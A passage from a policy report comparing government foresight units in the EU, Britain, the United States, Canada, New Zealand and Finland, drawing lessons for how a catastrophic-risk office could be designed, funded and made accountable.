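The European Commission lists several measures under "foresight and anticipation", including a comprehensive EU assessment of risks and threats, a crisis dashboard for decision-makers and a stronger Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which organises help between countries during disasters. The assessment is closest to the work of a catastrophic-risk office. It resembles the confidential assessment behind Britain's risk register, except that the EU's 27 national governments hold most of the information and nearly all of the equipment.

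The Commission planned the risk assessment for 2026, but no public version seems to have appeared by November. Officials may have finished one and kept it classified, since a list of Europe's weakest points would be useful to Russia. The Commission has delivered other parts of the strategy, including guidelines in November on what people should keep at home to get through a 72-hour emergency (EUbusiness, *EU issues guidelines on how Europeans can prepare for a crisis*, 2026). Earlier in the year, senior officials met at the strategy's first anniversary conference to review progress and set out the next steps towards "a fully operational Preparedness Union", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU hosts high-level conference to mark one year of its Preparedness Union*.

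The Council of the European Union's *Common Understanding* (2026), published in July, is easy to confuse with the missing all-hazards assessment that the Preparedness Union Strategy promised. It covers the EU's strategic environment rather than all hazards, so it doesn't fulfil that promise. It came through the committee of member states' ambassadors and follows up a commitment in the EU's 2022 defence plan to assess threats more often. CSDS (2026), a policy brief from a security research centre in Brussels, notes that the Council's document has 20 public pages, while its 2021 predecessor was a four-page memo. The added openness is welcome, though the brief assumes that the public version is somewhat sanitised.

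The assessment can draw on a scientific report on 47 risks, which was written to give the strategy an evidence base and is described in PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing*. The risks include cross-border risks, emerging risks and unlikely but very harmful events, which the Blackett review had studied for Britain. The researchers reviewed existing reports and scientific publications, so their work should be strongest on dangers that have already been described.

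It is harder to establish whether foresight staff contribute to the assessment. They appear to work on the same problems. The JRC has published "Risks on the Horizon", a foresight study meant to improve preparedness for unexpected developments. The Commission's page for its *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* describes the report as building on the preparedness strategy, but that is evidence of preparedness policy influencing the foresight report, rather than of foresight staff contributing to the assessment. None of these documents gives foresight staff a defined part in the assessment, such as supplying its list of emerging risks or testing its conclusions against scenarios. The Commission files the assessment under foresight, which suggests that it intends the two to be linked but doesn't show who is in the drafting group.

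The JRC's most useful contribution may be a study published in September 2026. The Brussels Times reports in *EU warned on disaster resilience gaps as 2040 risks could overwhelm systems* that the study used foresight to identify 12 capabilities that Europe will need for disasters by 2040. They include early warning, cyber resilience and cooperation across borders, and the top priority was keeping essential services running. The JRC recommends planning around such capabilities instead of single hazards, much as the House of Lords committee did for Britain. A hospital with its own power supply, for example, is better off in a cyberattack, a storm or a war.

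The study leaves the work of preparing to others, and preparedness remains mainly a national responsibility. BST Europe reports that only eight member states want a stronger role for the EU, and warns that the strategy could go unused. The EU's own security think tank, EUISS, found in July 2026 that preparedness efforts were still fragmented. Its *Not just an addendum* (2026) proposed an EU planning capability for resilience, which would coordinate civilian and military work. Such a body might make use of the JRC's findings, which now lack a user, provided that national governments let it see their plans. An assessment that ranked 47 risks without identifying which countries had spare generators would improve the Commission's list of risks but add little to its capacity to respond.

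## Closed and surviving foresight units in Britain, the United States and Canada

The European Commission can relax its foresight rule at any time, and most governments can close a foresight unit just as easily. This is a particular problem for work on catastrophic risks, because a unit may have to last for decades before the event it warns about occurs. Since 2016 the British and American governments have each closed a prominent foresight team. Canada's Policy Horizons has outlasted several governments and recently received a larger budget.

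### The Day review

In 2012 Britain's cabinet secretary, Sir Jeremy Heywood, asked Jon Day, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, to review how the civil service looked ahead. Two years earlier, the Cabinet Office had scrapped a horizon-scanning team that dealt mainly with security. Ross (2013), in *Civil servants have built a telescope*, said that decision showed "a remarkable lack of foresight". Day submitted his review at the end of 2012. According to Chambers (2013), in *New structure to help plan for long term*, the government declassified it in January 2013 and accepted all its recommendations.

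In the Cabinet Office's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (2012), Day listed 21 departments and agencies that scanned regularly, but found that senior officials made little use of the results. Analysts often chose their own subjects without knowing who would use the work, and they wrote long papers that rarely explained what the findings meant for policy. Scans that a department had commissioned for its own purposes had more effect than scans on subjects that crossed departments. This is discouraging for catastrophic risks, most of which cross departments.

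Specialist officials used the term "horizon scanning" for one technique among several, while their senior customers used it for any attempt to look beyond the present. Day thought this confusion might help explain why earlier efforts had failed.

He mainly proposed a set of committees. The cabinet secretary would formally own and champion horizon scanning. Five or six of the most senior civil servants, including the chief scientific adviser, would advise him and meet once a term to decide how to act on the findings. Below them, a group of directors would meet every quarter to challenge the findings and choose the most important. Departments would take turns leading the analysis. A secretariat of three or four people would coordinate the work without writing any scans, and departments would have to fund those posts from their existing budgets.

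The British version resembled Singapore's Strategic Futures Network, which the head of the civil service also chairs. But staff at Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures do their own research, whereas the British one relied on other people's analysts and money. It also made Heywood accountable for the scanning but did not settle who would be accountable for each risk it found. His advisers could refer a matter to the cabinet or the National Security Council, but a department would still have to act on it.

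### The programme and its critics

The Horizon Scanning Programme began in July 2013. Ten months later the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported that it had "substantial weaknesses", according to UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014). The committee's chair, Andrew Miller, called the programme "little more than an echo chamber for Government views" because its new groups consisted entirely of civil servants. The committee also complained of weak ministerial oversight and of secrecy, since the programme had no web page of its own. In *Select committee attacks ‘flawed’ horizon-scanning programme* (Chambers, 2014), a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that a minister, Oliver Letwin, oversaw the work and that staff did seek outside views, but admitted that they had published more slowly than they would have liked.

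The government's formal reply, in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Government horizon scanning* (2014), describes a two-day symposium with more than 200 delegates and a group on emerging technologies that included the Royal Society and BP. In March 2014, before the MPs reported, Heywood merged the Cabinet Office secretariat with GO-Science's scanning centre. The government refused to introduce regular reviews of departments' scanning or to move GO-Science into the Cabinet Office.

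The MPs had wanted that move because they thought the Foresight projects were excellent and that only GO-Science's position in the business department, away from the centre of government, kept them from having more effect on policy. The flooding project is evidence against this, since it reached the Treasury from the same department, with help from Defra. The programme at the centre of government also later ended, while GO-Science's foresight work continued.

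The programme's most specific claim of influence concerned resource nationalism, in which countries restrict foreign access to their raw materials. A scan of the subject led the government to set up a group of directors from across departments to follow up the scan's recommendations. The reply to the MPs doesn't record any decisions by the group.

HM Government gave the committee a much longer list of successes in 2013, but most of them had nothing to do with the new programme. The list counts forecasts of pupil numbers and road traffic as horizon scanning, along with the Pensions Commission's reports, a definition so broad that almost any government would meet it. The list also credits Foresight with a £55 million investment in diagnostics, which was the planned maximum for the programme that followed the infectious diseases project. A government witness told the MPs that the time Whitehall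 spent thinking about the future was "very large indeed", according to UK Parliament, but this described effort rather than results.

In December 2014 the programme published papers from its first year on resources, emerging economies, new technologies and young people's attitudes. Judging by their subjects, the papers were unlikely to embarrass a minister. The Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014) notes that Heywood's advisory group had seen them before publication.

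### How the British programme ended

The programme's end is harder to trace than its beginning. Heywood was still responsible for it in January 2016, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning helping policy makers in an uncertain world* (2016). The Government Office for Science's *Annual Report 2016-17* still described it as a joint programme with the Cabinet Office. The government later added the notice "This team no longer exists" to the official page of the *Horizon Scanning Programme team*, without giving a date or reason.

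Sir Mark Walport, who co-chaired the directors' group, was leaving his post as chief scientific adviser when the 2016–17 report appeared. The Brexit referendum had also given senior officials a great deal of urgent work. Either could have contributed, but that is a guess. The advisory group's minutes, which the MPs had asked the government to publish, would show whether its members had stopped attending.

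Some of the work moved elsewhere. *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*, from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes a foresight team in the Cabinet Office's Joint Data and Analysis Centre, with which GO-Science now works. In its 2025 guide, GO-Science still uses Day's definition of horizon scanning and calls his recommendations influential. They did influence how officials describe the work, but his larger aim was for the heads of departments to discuss the findings every term, and it is unclear whether they still do.

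### Global Trends and the 2008 pandemic passage

The American series was older and far better known. The National Intelligence Council is a body of senior analysts in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's 18 intelligence organisations. From 1997 the council published *Global Trends* every four or five years, looking 15 to 20 years ahead. Its Strategic Futures Group wrote the later editions. The last, *Global Trends 2040*, warned of disease, inequality, climate change and a sharper rivalry between China and an American-led coalition (Taipei Times, 2021).

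The 2008 edition, *Global Trends 2025*, became famous during Covid-19. It was named after the year it looked towards, and is separate from the edition that the group drafted for publication in 2025. The blogger grizzom (2021) reproduces its passage on disease in *Potential Emergence of a Global Pandemic (2008)*. The council wrote that a "novel, highly transmissible, and virulent human respiratory illness" for which there were no adequate countermeasures could start a pandemic, and discussed bird flu as a possible source. If a pandemic came by 2025, it wrote, countries would struggle to control the movement of people trying to avoid infection or reach supplies, and tension within and between countries would become more likely.

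This describes the border closures of 2020 quite well, and more vividly than Britain's 2006 summary did. But the statement was conditional and gave no probability, and pandemics were already a familiar worry five years after SARS. The American government had published a national strategy for pandemic influenza in 2005, so the report did not start the country's preparations. Like the British summary, the report set no targets for any agency.

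On the four tests, *Global Trends* was certainly read, and journalists and scholars cited it widely. To show that it changed a decision, an official would have to name that decision, which is hard to do for a report that covers the whole world over 20 years.

### Why the Strategic Futures Group closed

Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced the group's closure in August 2025 as part of a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0. The reorganisation launched in the week before 25 August (ODNI news release, 2025). The agency planned to remove or merge components it considered redundant or overly partisan, according to Nextgov's *US spy chief announces plans to shrink ODNI* (2025).

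ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gives the official reasons. It accuses the group of neglecting its founding purpose, and says that elements of the intelligence agencies' "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's staff had reviewed the draft of the 2025 report and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to spread a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

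The charge of neglect is hard to reconcile with the rest of the fact sheet. According to it, the group's main job was to produce a global trends report every four years, and it had drafted one on schedule. The charge of bias is more serious, since analysts can slant a report through what they emphasise. But ODNI did not quote a biased passage or name a standard that the draft had broken. Those standards require analysis to be independent of political considerations, so a conflict with the president's priorities is not a breach.

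Saving money does not seem to have been the motive for closing the Strategic Futures Group. The fact sheet lists expected annual savings for four other components, from $7 million for a centre on foreign influence to $40 million for the intelligence university, but none for the group.

Critics offered a different explanation. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told *The New York Times* that the draft's findings on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Paul Pillar, who once served on the National Intelligence Council, accused Gabbard of censorship in a column also available as QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He pointed out that earlier editions had identified the possibility of a global pandemic and greater migration.

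The former officials' account fits the government's complaint, because a report that treated climate change as a major threat would have run counter to the president's priorities. However, Pillar's defence rests on earlier editions, which can't show that the 2025 draft was sound. Publishing the draft and the review together would let outsiders judge. Even if the review was right, Gabbard could have sent the draft back for correction, as editors usually do with a bad report.

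The same announcement cut back the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which worked on subjects closer to catastrophic risk than most of those the futures group wrote about. ODNI argued that other staff already monitored weapons of mass destruction and that action on global health fell well outside its core mission. The director objected to a partisan report, but also generally preferred near-term work, and ODNI told its research agency to fund solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might never matter.

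### A survey of federal foresight offices

The closure was part of a wider decline, according to the Federal Foresight Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for foresight in the American government. The group compared foresight capacity in 2024 and 2025 across 33 organisations that had practised foresight formally in either year. Two of its founders, Kara Cunzeman and Robin Champ, told Federal News Network that 24 of the organisations, about 73%, had lost funding, staff or influence, and several had closed. Some others had grown.

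The researchers first emailed the foresight staff they already knew. A handful replied, and the other messages bounced. They then used personal contacts to find offices and interviewed people there. This was probably the only workable method, but it makes the sample unreliable. The survey may understate the losses, because an office that had closed completely may have left nobody to contact. It may also overstate them, because people who had suffered cuts may have been keener to talk to campaigners.

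The 73% also combines lost budgets, which are a matter of record, with lost influence, which is usually someone's impression. The survey has no comparison group, and many federal offices with no connection to foresight lost staff that year. ODNI alone had already shrunk by nearly 30% before the August announcement. To show that agencies singled out foresight, a researcher would need to compare these 33 offices with ordinary planning teams in the same departments. Cunzeman herself said some of the decline might be the normal effect of a new administration concentrating on quick results.

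Federal rules did not prevent the cuts. Circular A-11, the government's guidance to agencies on budgets and planning, describes strategic foresight as good practice. Champ said this was not enough unless leaders valued the work, and that agencies could treat it as a formality. Critics have the same fear about the European Commission's requirement.

Champ's best example of lasting foresight is the Coast Guard's Project Evergreen, which has written scenarios for more than 20 years. She finds that each of the five scenarios from 2005 sounds a little like 2020 or 2021. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the scenarios are very different from one another and a resemblance they all share can't be very specific. The project's longevity is still interesting, since the Coast Guard runs the exercise for its own planning and so knows what it would lose by stopping.

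### Policy Horizons Canada

Canada's federal government created Policy Horizons in 1996 as a research secretariat inside the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. The secretariat became a foresight centre in 2010, under a Conservative government, and continued under the Liberals from 2015. The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) describes the unit as studying emerging issues, discussing them with officials and training public servants in foresight. Civil service leaders asked it to train 150 junior officials in 2008 and another 80 in 2017.

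A steering committee of deputy ministers, the civil servants who run Canada's departments, oversees Policy Horizons Canada. The Privy Council Office has a seat on the committee and helps to carry the unit's findings into ordinary policy-making. The unit is administratively part of Employment and Social Development Canada. That department's *Deputy Minister Steering Committee for Policy Horizons Canada* (2020) is the public record of a briefing note for its deputy minister, marked "For Information" under "Action Required".

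In January 2026 the Western Standard, a conservative news outlet, citing the Ottawa news service Blacklock's Reporter, reported that the cabinet had approved a 6% increase in the unit's budget, to C$3.8 million. Canada's signals intelligence agency contributed C$150,000 and the federal council that funds social science research contributed C$65,000. The government gave no reason for the increase. A 6% rise to C$3.8 million is about C$215,000, the sum of the two contributions, so the increase probably came entirely from these two bodies, with no new money from the finance ministry. That may be a better sign for the unit than a general increase, if the two bodies were paying for work they wanted.

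Policy Horizons also publishes gloomy reports. One describes a Canada in 2040 where people are so poor that they hunt, fish and forage on public land against the rules. Another suggests that many Canadians could lose faith in the government's ability to provide housing and education. The unit wrote that the 2040 scenario was plausible but not a preferred future. The Western Standard still called the reports predictions. This misunderstanding is common, and it gives ministers a reason to prefer a unit that attracts less attention.

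The School of International Futures gave Canada its top score for impact, though its case study doesn't name a policy that changed because of Policy Horizons. According to the case study, the unit judges its influence by asking steering committee members and users in departments how much they value the work, and by tracking the number and type of requests it receives. These measures are sensible for managing the unit, but the people who answer have chosen to use the service or sit on its committee, and demand is as weak a sign of changed plans as it was for GO-Science's AI scenarios. The types of request could be more revealing, because a department that asks for help with a decision due in six months is taking a bigger risk on foresight than one that asks for a speaker.

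The Sustainable Governance Indicators, a German foundation's comparison of how countries are run, is much less favourable. Its assessors found little strategic foresight in Canada. They also found that electoral cycles drive many decisions and that neither the prime minister's office nor the Privy Council Office has a unit for medium- and long-term scenarios. Both judgements could be right, because a country can produce plenty of foresight and still make decisions for the next election. Together they are a good reason not to treat the survival of Policy Horizons as evidence that it matters. At C$3.8 million, it is too small to attract much attention at budget time, and nobody has a motive to close it because it never obstructs anyone.

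Other Canadian units have not lasted as long. Health Canada set up a foresight unit in 2006 and closed it in 2009, the year of the swine flu pandemic, but the department had some foresight capability again by 2021. The foreign ministry's foresight function also lapsed until officials revived it in 2015.

### What each unit had behind it

| | UK Horizon Scanning Programme | US Strategic Futures Group | Policy Horizons Canada |
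|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision after a review | Part of the National Intelligence Council, with no law of its own | Government decision |
| Money | Three or four posts from existing budgets, as planned | No separate figure published | About C$3.8 million a year, with transfers from other bodies |
| Senior patron | Cabinet secretary | Director of national intelligence | Committee of deputy ministers |
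| Unwelcome findings | Few obvious ones in the published papers | Published until 2021; the 2025 draft withheld | Publishes bleak scenarios |
| Outcome | Ended after 2016–17 | Closed in August 2025 | Active, with a larger budget |

None of the three units had a law of its own, so legal status can't explain why only one survived, and the comparison can't show whether a law would have saved the other two. Their funding differed more clearly. The Canadian unit has a publicly visible budget that other agencies contribute to, while the British secretariat depended on posts that departments gave up and could presumably take back.

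The units also had different kinds of patrons. Heywood was a career official with a strong interest in the programme, but he was one person and had the whole civil service to run. The American group answered to a political appointee, who was best placed to protect it but could also close it. In Canada, several deputy ministers act as patrons, so when one leaves, the others still know the unit.

Willingness to publish unwelcome findings is not a simple predictor of survival, since the most outspoken unit is still open and the most cautious has closed. Timing may matter more. *Global Trends* usually appeared around the start of a presidential term, so each edition reached a new team with new priorities. It survived four changes of party in the White House and ended with the fifth, which suggests that a long record offers less protection than it seems to. Policy Horizons can choose when to release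 a scenario, so it can avoid the weeks when a new government is looking for things to cut.

The units that lasted also had users who would notice if they closed. The Coast Guard plans with its own scenarios, and Canadian departments send Policy Horizons requests and staff to train. The British programme coordinated work that departments were already doing, so the departments could carry on without it. If this explanation is right, members of the Policy Horizons steering committee should be able to say what work their departments would have to take on if it closed. Their answers would be better evidence of its value than their satisfaction with it.

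## What the cases imply for the design of a catastrophic-risk office

The table records each case's status separately from its results on the four tests because a foresight unit can survive without visibly changing policy. The table relies on public evidence, which puts Singapore at a disadvantage because much of its work is private.

| Case | Place in government | Owner of the findings | Read | Cited | Decision changed | Capacity when the event came | Status |
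|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's CSF | Prime Minister's Office | Ministries, through the planning cycle | Yes | Little public trace | Possibly a volunteering council | Not shown | Active, about ten staff |
| Singapore's RAHS | National security secretariat, Prime Minister's Office | Agencies that chose to take part | Yes | Little public trace | None named | Not shown; dormitories unprepared for Covid-19 | Unclear since 2017 |
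| UK flooding and obesity projects | GO-Science | Defra; Department of Health | Yes | Yes | Flood funding, in part; an obesity observatory | Little by the 2007 floods; obesity no lower | Projects finished |
| UK pandemic and rare-risk warnings | GO-Science | Defra for animals; nobody clearly for people | Yes | Yes | Two research funding decisions | No link shown to capacity in 2020 | Projects finished |
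| UK AI scenarios | GO-Science | None assigned | Yes | In the 2023 summit paper | None named | No event yet | Revised in June 2026 |
| European Commission | Secretariat-General and JRC | Department drafting each law | Yes | Yes | None proven; customs reform is plausible | Commission called its own crisis management reactive | Active |
| Three national units | UK Cabinet Office; US intelligence director's office; a Canadian social affairs department | Senior officials in the UK; none in the US; departments that ask in Canada | Yes | Yes for the US, unclear for the others | None named | Not shown | UK and US closed; Canada active |

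Nearly all the units got their work read, and most got it into official documents, but far fewer changed anything. Good public evidence that a project changed a government decision exists only for three British projects, on flooding, obesity and infectious diseases. Nobody has shown that a foresight unit in any of the seven cases gave its country a capacity that was later used in an emergency.

Each of those three projects had a sponsoring department with a budget. Defra, which sponsored the infectious diseases project, did far more with the findings than the health department did. But Defra was also keener from the start, so sponsorship may not explain the whole difference.

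The obesity case is an exception to the pattern, because its owner had money and a strategy but little power over the causes of obesity. The AI Security Institute is an exception in the other direction, because OpenAI repaired some safeguards after the Institute's tests even though the Institute could not order it to.

The three successful projects in the table came from GO-Science rather than a unit at the centre of government, so closeness to the head of government doesn't predict results in these cases.

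### How far the comparative studies agree

The School of International Futures compared eight countries for GO-Science in 2021, using a literature review, interviews and a workshop of more than 30 practitioners. It found "a failure to integrate, act or sustain attention" on pandemics, although many foresight and planning exercises had identified them as a key issue. This matches the British record and is the study's most important finding for a catastrophic-risk office. Some interviewees, in Malaysia and elsewhere, saw the pandemic as proof that foresight work was valuable, even where it had been ignored. But a warning protects people only if someone acts on it.

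The study's scores are less useful. The researchers scored the countries from what they already knew, to choose case studies, and agreed the scores with GO-Science. They also counted a system's capacity to survive changes of government as part of its impact. Canada's top score therefore partly reflects Policy Horizons' survival, and isn't independent evidence that it changed policy.

Switzerland's civil protection office commissioned a comparison of horizon scanning in Britain, Singapore and the Netherlands to help it decide whether to set up its own. In *Horizon Scanning in Government*, Habegger (2009) concluded that new insights will not become policy without strong backing from senior policy-makers, and that everyone involved soon loses interest if the results don't feed into decisions. He approved of Britain's requirement that each project have a sponsoring minister and an action plan.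 Officials from the three programmes checked his accounts, which probably made the descriptions more accurate and the criticism milder.

Habegger also wrote, citing a 2002 British Cabinet Office paper, that scenarios had enabled Singapore to react faster than its neighbours to the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. The School of International Futures made a very similar claim about the 2008 crisis without giving a source. Later writers may have moved the story from one crisis to the other, though that is a guess. Peter Ho listed the Asian crisis among the shocks that Singapore's scenarios had failed to anticipate.

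*Strategic Foresight in Public Policy* (Habegger, 2010), a journal article on the same three countries, describes two ways in which foresight contributes. It gives policy-makers knowledge about trends, and it helps them learn together until they share a view of the future. Slides by the Centre for Strategic Futures (2019) describe the second in much the same way, as developing "a common understanding and vocabulary". Both contributions are real, but neither includes practical preparations such as buying ventilators, so an office modelled on them would have to add those.

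For its 2011 monograph on Finland, Singapore and the EU, *Practising Strategic Foresight in Government*, the Singapore research school RSIS asked nine experts how to strengthen the link between foresight and decisions. The question implies that the link needed strengthening even in countries that others visit to learn from. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* reviewed 129 scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025 and found that early signals remain hard to interpret, even with newer methods such as AI-assisted analysis. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (2024) studied foresight in foreign ministries, mostly through interviews in 12 countries, and declined to offer a single blueprint.

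The studies agree on much, including the need for senior support and the difficulty of tracing effects, but they often rely on the same kind of source. OECD's *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance* (2021) drew on staff from CSF and Policy Horizons, among other units. Three studies that draw on foresight staff and conclude that foresight needs stronger backing are weaker evidence than three independent findings.

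### Closeness or independence

The School of International Futures found that central units had more influence the nearer they were to power. All the countries it studied except the United States had such a unit, and the units at arm's length had a partner inside the executive. Proximity helps because a head of government can settle disputes between ministries over who pays, and a unit close by hears about decisions before they are made.

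British history shows the drawbacks of placing an office at the centre of government. Edward Heath set up the Central Policy Review Staff as a central think tank in 1971, and it closed in 1983. Tony Blair's government had formed the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit by 2002, and it closed in 2010. Both closed under later governments. Central units are also given other people's urgent work. A participant in the 2021 workshop complained that governments "overload the unit with other capabilities", which paralyses its foresight work. Departments often thought central units knew too little about putting policy into practice.

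Sitra, Finland's public fund for work on the future, avoids some of this. It answers to parliament and is funded by an endowment, so a new prime minister can't cut off its funding in one budget. But Sitra pays for research and experiments and has no authority over a ministry's emergency plans.

A catastrophic-risk office needs access to the prime minister more than an ordinary foresight unit does, because acting on its findings costs money and involves several departments. It could sit in the prime minister's department, with a head who serves a fixed term longer than a parliament and has the right to send findings directly to a parliamentary committee. No rule can stop a prime minister from still excluding the head from meetings.

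### A broad scan or a short list

The British Horizon Scanning Centre, which GO-Science's predecessor opened in 2004, shows what a broad search produces. Its Delta Scan drew on more than 250 science and technology experts, and its Sigma Scan summarised other people's scans across all public policy. Both looked up to 50 years ahead. Each issue became a short paper with labels for likelihood, impact and speed, and departments had to work out which papers mattered to them. Jon Day found in 2012 that senior officials made little use of scanning in general.

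A short list of catastrophic risks makes it easier to hire the right experts and check progress every year. It also suits dangers that no department will ask the office to study. RAHS had to attract willing partners and drifted towards housing and education. A fixed list would have made that drift harder.

The danger is that the list goes stale. Britain's pandemic planners had a very short list that included influenza. If an office's list names particular diseases or weapons, its staff will prepare for those and feel safe. Entries that describe effects, such as a fast-spreading disease of any origin or a month without electricity, cover more threats that nobody foresaw. The office would still need to spend some staff time, perhaps a fifth, scanning broadly for new entries, and outsiders should be able to propose additions.

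### Laws that require governments to look ahead

New Zealand has tested a legal duty more directly than any of the seven cases. Its Public Service Act 2020 required the head of every department to publish a long-term insights briefing at least once every three years. The Department of Corrections' *Long-Term Insights Briefing 2026* (2026) explains that these briefings cover trends, risks and opportunities, with options for responding. Officials write them independently of ministers, and they are not government policy.

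New Zealand Parliament's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* (2026), in force since 3 June, ended that duty and replaced the departmental briefings with a single one. The head of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet must give it to the prime minister at least once in every three-year period starting on 1 June 2026, so the next briefing could arrive as late as May 2029. The department head must still work independently of ministers and consult the public on a draft. The 2020 law had also required consultation on the choice of subject.

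RNZ (2026), the public broadcaster, reported that the change reduced 34 reports to one. A single briefing has some advantages for catastrophic risks, because the prime minister's department can choose a disaster that spans several fields, while a department writing about its own field is unlikely to. But one official now chooses the only subject, and it might be one such as housing rather than a catastrophic risk. The Taxpayers' Union warned in its *Supplementary Submission on Long-Term Insights Briefings* that the change could concentrate control and reduce the range of analysis. The objection is notable because this pressure group usually wants less bureaucracy. It proposed joint briefings for each sector, led by departments and coordinated from the centre.

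Opposition to the amending bill was strong, but little of it concerned foresight. Of 94 submitters, 68 opposed the bill and 5 supported it (New Zealand Parliament, 2025). Most submissions dealt with the removal of diversity provisions (RNZ, 2025), although the parliamentary committee that examined the bill listed concern about long-term focus among the main themes. The clerk of the House, parliament's senior official, also raised concerns about the briefings.

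Departments had completed only one round by October 2025, too few to show whether the duty changed policy. Neither version of the law requires a minister to reply. The prime minister must present the briefing to parliament but does not have to act on it.

Another duty in the 2026 Act is closer to what a catastrophic-risk office needs. Every public service agency must have arrangements to keep its critical services running during and after any disruption, and must show its plan to the Public Service Commissioner on request. This duty covers the agencies' own work, not the country's hospitals or food supply, and it replaces an older requirement in civil defence law. But the commissioner can easily check whether an agency has a plan.

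Finland's arrangement is much older. Since the early 1990s each government has produced a Report on the Future once a term, an obligation that comes more from parliament's demand than from a detailed statute. The Prime Minister's Office prepares the report with experts and the public, and parliament's 17-member Committee for the Future then examines it and responds. Separately, each of the 12 ministries reviews the problems in its field about a year before an election, in time for parties to use the results in their programmes.

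EPTA's *Developing Foresight-Based Systems* calls Finnish reports "very influential" and says election campaigns and government programmes take them up. EPTA is a network of bodies that advise parliaments on technology, so it has reason to favour the model. Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Capacity for Strategic Foresight and Anticipatory Innovation* also praises Finland, but some of its praise repeats how the prime minister's foresight staff describe themselves.

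Evidence from people who looked for effects is less flattering. OECD's *Towards an anticipatory innovation governance model in Finland* (2021) set out six challenges for the Finnish government, the first of which concerned strategic foresight. This criticism is more telling because OECD's *Assessment of the Finnish Governance system and its anticipatory capacity* started from a high opinion of how Finland governs itself. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Monitoring of the operating environment* (2022) advised that officials who prepare decisions should know different ways of using knowledge and plan for its use, which suggests that not every ministry does so. Demos Helsinki concludes that Finland and Singapore both still struggle to bring foresight fully into decisions.

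Finland's report has outlasted many changes of government, probably because a committee of parliament has the standing job of receiving it. New Zealand's departmental duty lasted about six years. In 1974 the US House of Representatives required nearly all its standing committees to do forecasting in their fields, but nobody receives the work. Some people told the School of International Futures that nobody held the committees to account, and that very few now do any forecasting.

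### A duty to answer

Most of the seven cases stalled at the department that would have had to pay for acting on the warning. A duty to answer warnings applies to that department, whereas a duty to look ahead applies to the people who write them.

Duties to respond to recommendations exist in other fields. When the US National Transportation Safety Board sends the transportation secretary a safety recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 created a commissioner whose recommendations public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow unless they have a good reason not to. They must also publish their response. Both laws let the recipient decide but require it to explain its decision.

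A duty to respond to foresight findings could easily produce formulaic replies instead of action. The health department responded to the 2006 findings on infectious disease by promising to consider them, and critics expect the same kind of reply under the European Commission's foresight rule.

A department could be required to accept the office's finding, reject it or propose another way to reach the same result, and in each case to name a responsible official and give a figure and a date. "We will consider testing capacity" would not meet this requirement. Even a bad reply has some use, because it leaves a dated record. Much of the detail about Britain's scanning programme is public only because the government had to answer the MPs who criticised it.

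### Technical staff and money for preparations

GO-Science's Foresight team had 27 permanent staff and about £3 million a year in 2008, according to Habegger, and relied on outside experts. Each project lasted 18 to 24 months and brought in up to six leading experts and 90 to 120 scientists. This gave a small team access to top specialists in any subject, but the scientists left when the project ended, and the follow-up suffered.

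The AI Security Institute keeps its specialists and can repeat a test when a new model appears. The equivalent for a catastrophic-risk office would be a few microbiologists, engineers and people who know how to design a hard exercise. They would need to know enough to recognize when a reassuring answer is wrong, but they would not need more expertise than the health department's scientists. Specialists are expensive and tend to overemphasize their own subject, so an office of twelve with five virologists would focus too much on viruses.

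Preparing for a catastrophe costs far more than scanning for one. The £560 million that Britain spent on influenza antivirals could have funded the whole Foresight programme, at £3 million a year, for more than 180 years. No advisory unit will have that much in its own budget. Finland's experience suggests that a dedicated levy can provide the money. A state agency there has a legal duty to hold emergency supplies, and a levy on energy pays for them. When Covid-19 arrived, Finland could open a store of masks while its neighbours were trying to buy them, although some of the masks were old and the agency then mishandled a purchase of new ones. The store owed more to Cold War planning and reserved funding than to the Report on the Future.

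If the office held the main preparation budget, departments might treat catastrophes as its responsibility, and it would lobby for its own programme like other public bodies. Both risks would be smaller if the office had only a modest fund to pay for the first year or two of a measure, after which the responsible department had to cover the cost. The finance ministry would have to agree to this in advance, and it would have good reason to resist, because every seed fund leads to spending in later years.

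### What legal protection buys

New Zealand's case can show what difference a law makes, unlike the three national units in the last row of the table, which had no laws of their own. New Zealand's government introduced its bill on 28 July 2025, and the change took effect in June 2026. In those ten months a committee heard objections, and one briefing survived. America's Strategic Futures Group had no such interval between the announcement of its closure and the closure itself.

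A statute delays closure and makes a government argue for it in public. That may save an office in a quiet year, but probably not after its opponents win an election. Statutes are also hard to change. An office whose law listed "pandemic influenza" in 2006 might have found it awkward to work on coronaviruses, so the law should set the office's duties and let the office decide which risks to cover.

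### What to publish

Outsiders can't correct the scenarios Singapore keeps private, and voters can't tell when a minister ignores one. The Commission publishes its work but probably softens it first.

Catastrophic risks add a stronger reason for secrecy, because some details would help an attacker. But the public needs few of those details to hold a department to account. People can know that a department had 90 days to report how many tests it could run, and what it reported, without knowing which supplier had a security gap. An office could publish each finding and each reply, and put dangerous details in an annex for ministers and a few members of parliament with security clearance. Officials will be tempted to put embarrassing facts in the annex too, so someone outside the office, such as the national auditor, would need to check what goes there.

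### One warning through two offices

Suppose in February 2030 a horizon scanner in a country of 20 million people collects three items. A company that sells genetic material turned away a customer with false credentials and had nobody to report it to. A scientific review reports that work that once needed a large specialist team now needs a small one. A trade survey finds that many suppliers barely check their customers. Experts conclude that an engineered respiratory virus is unlikely in any given year but has become easier to make.

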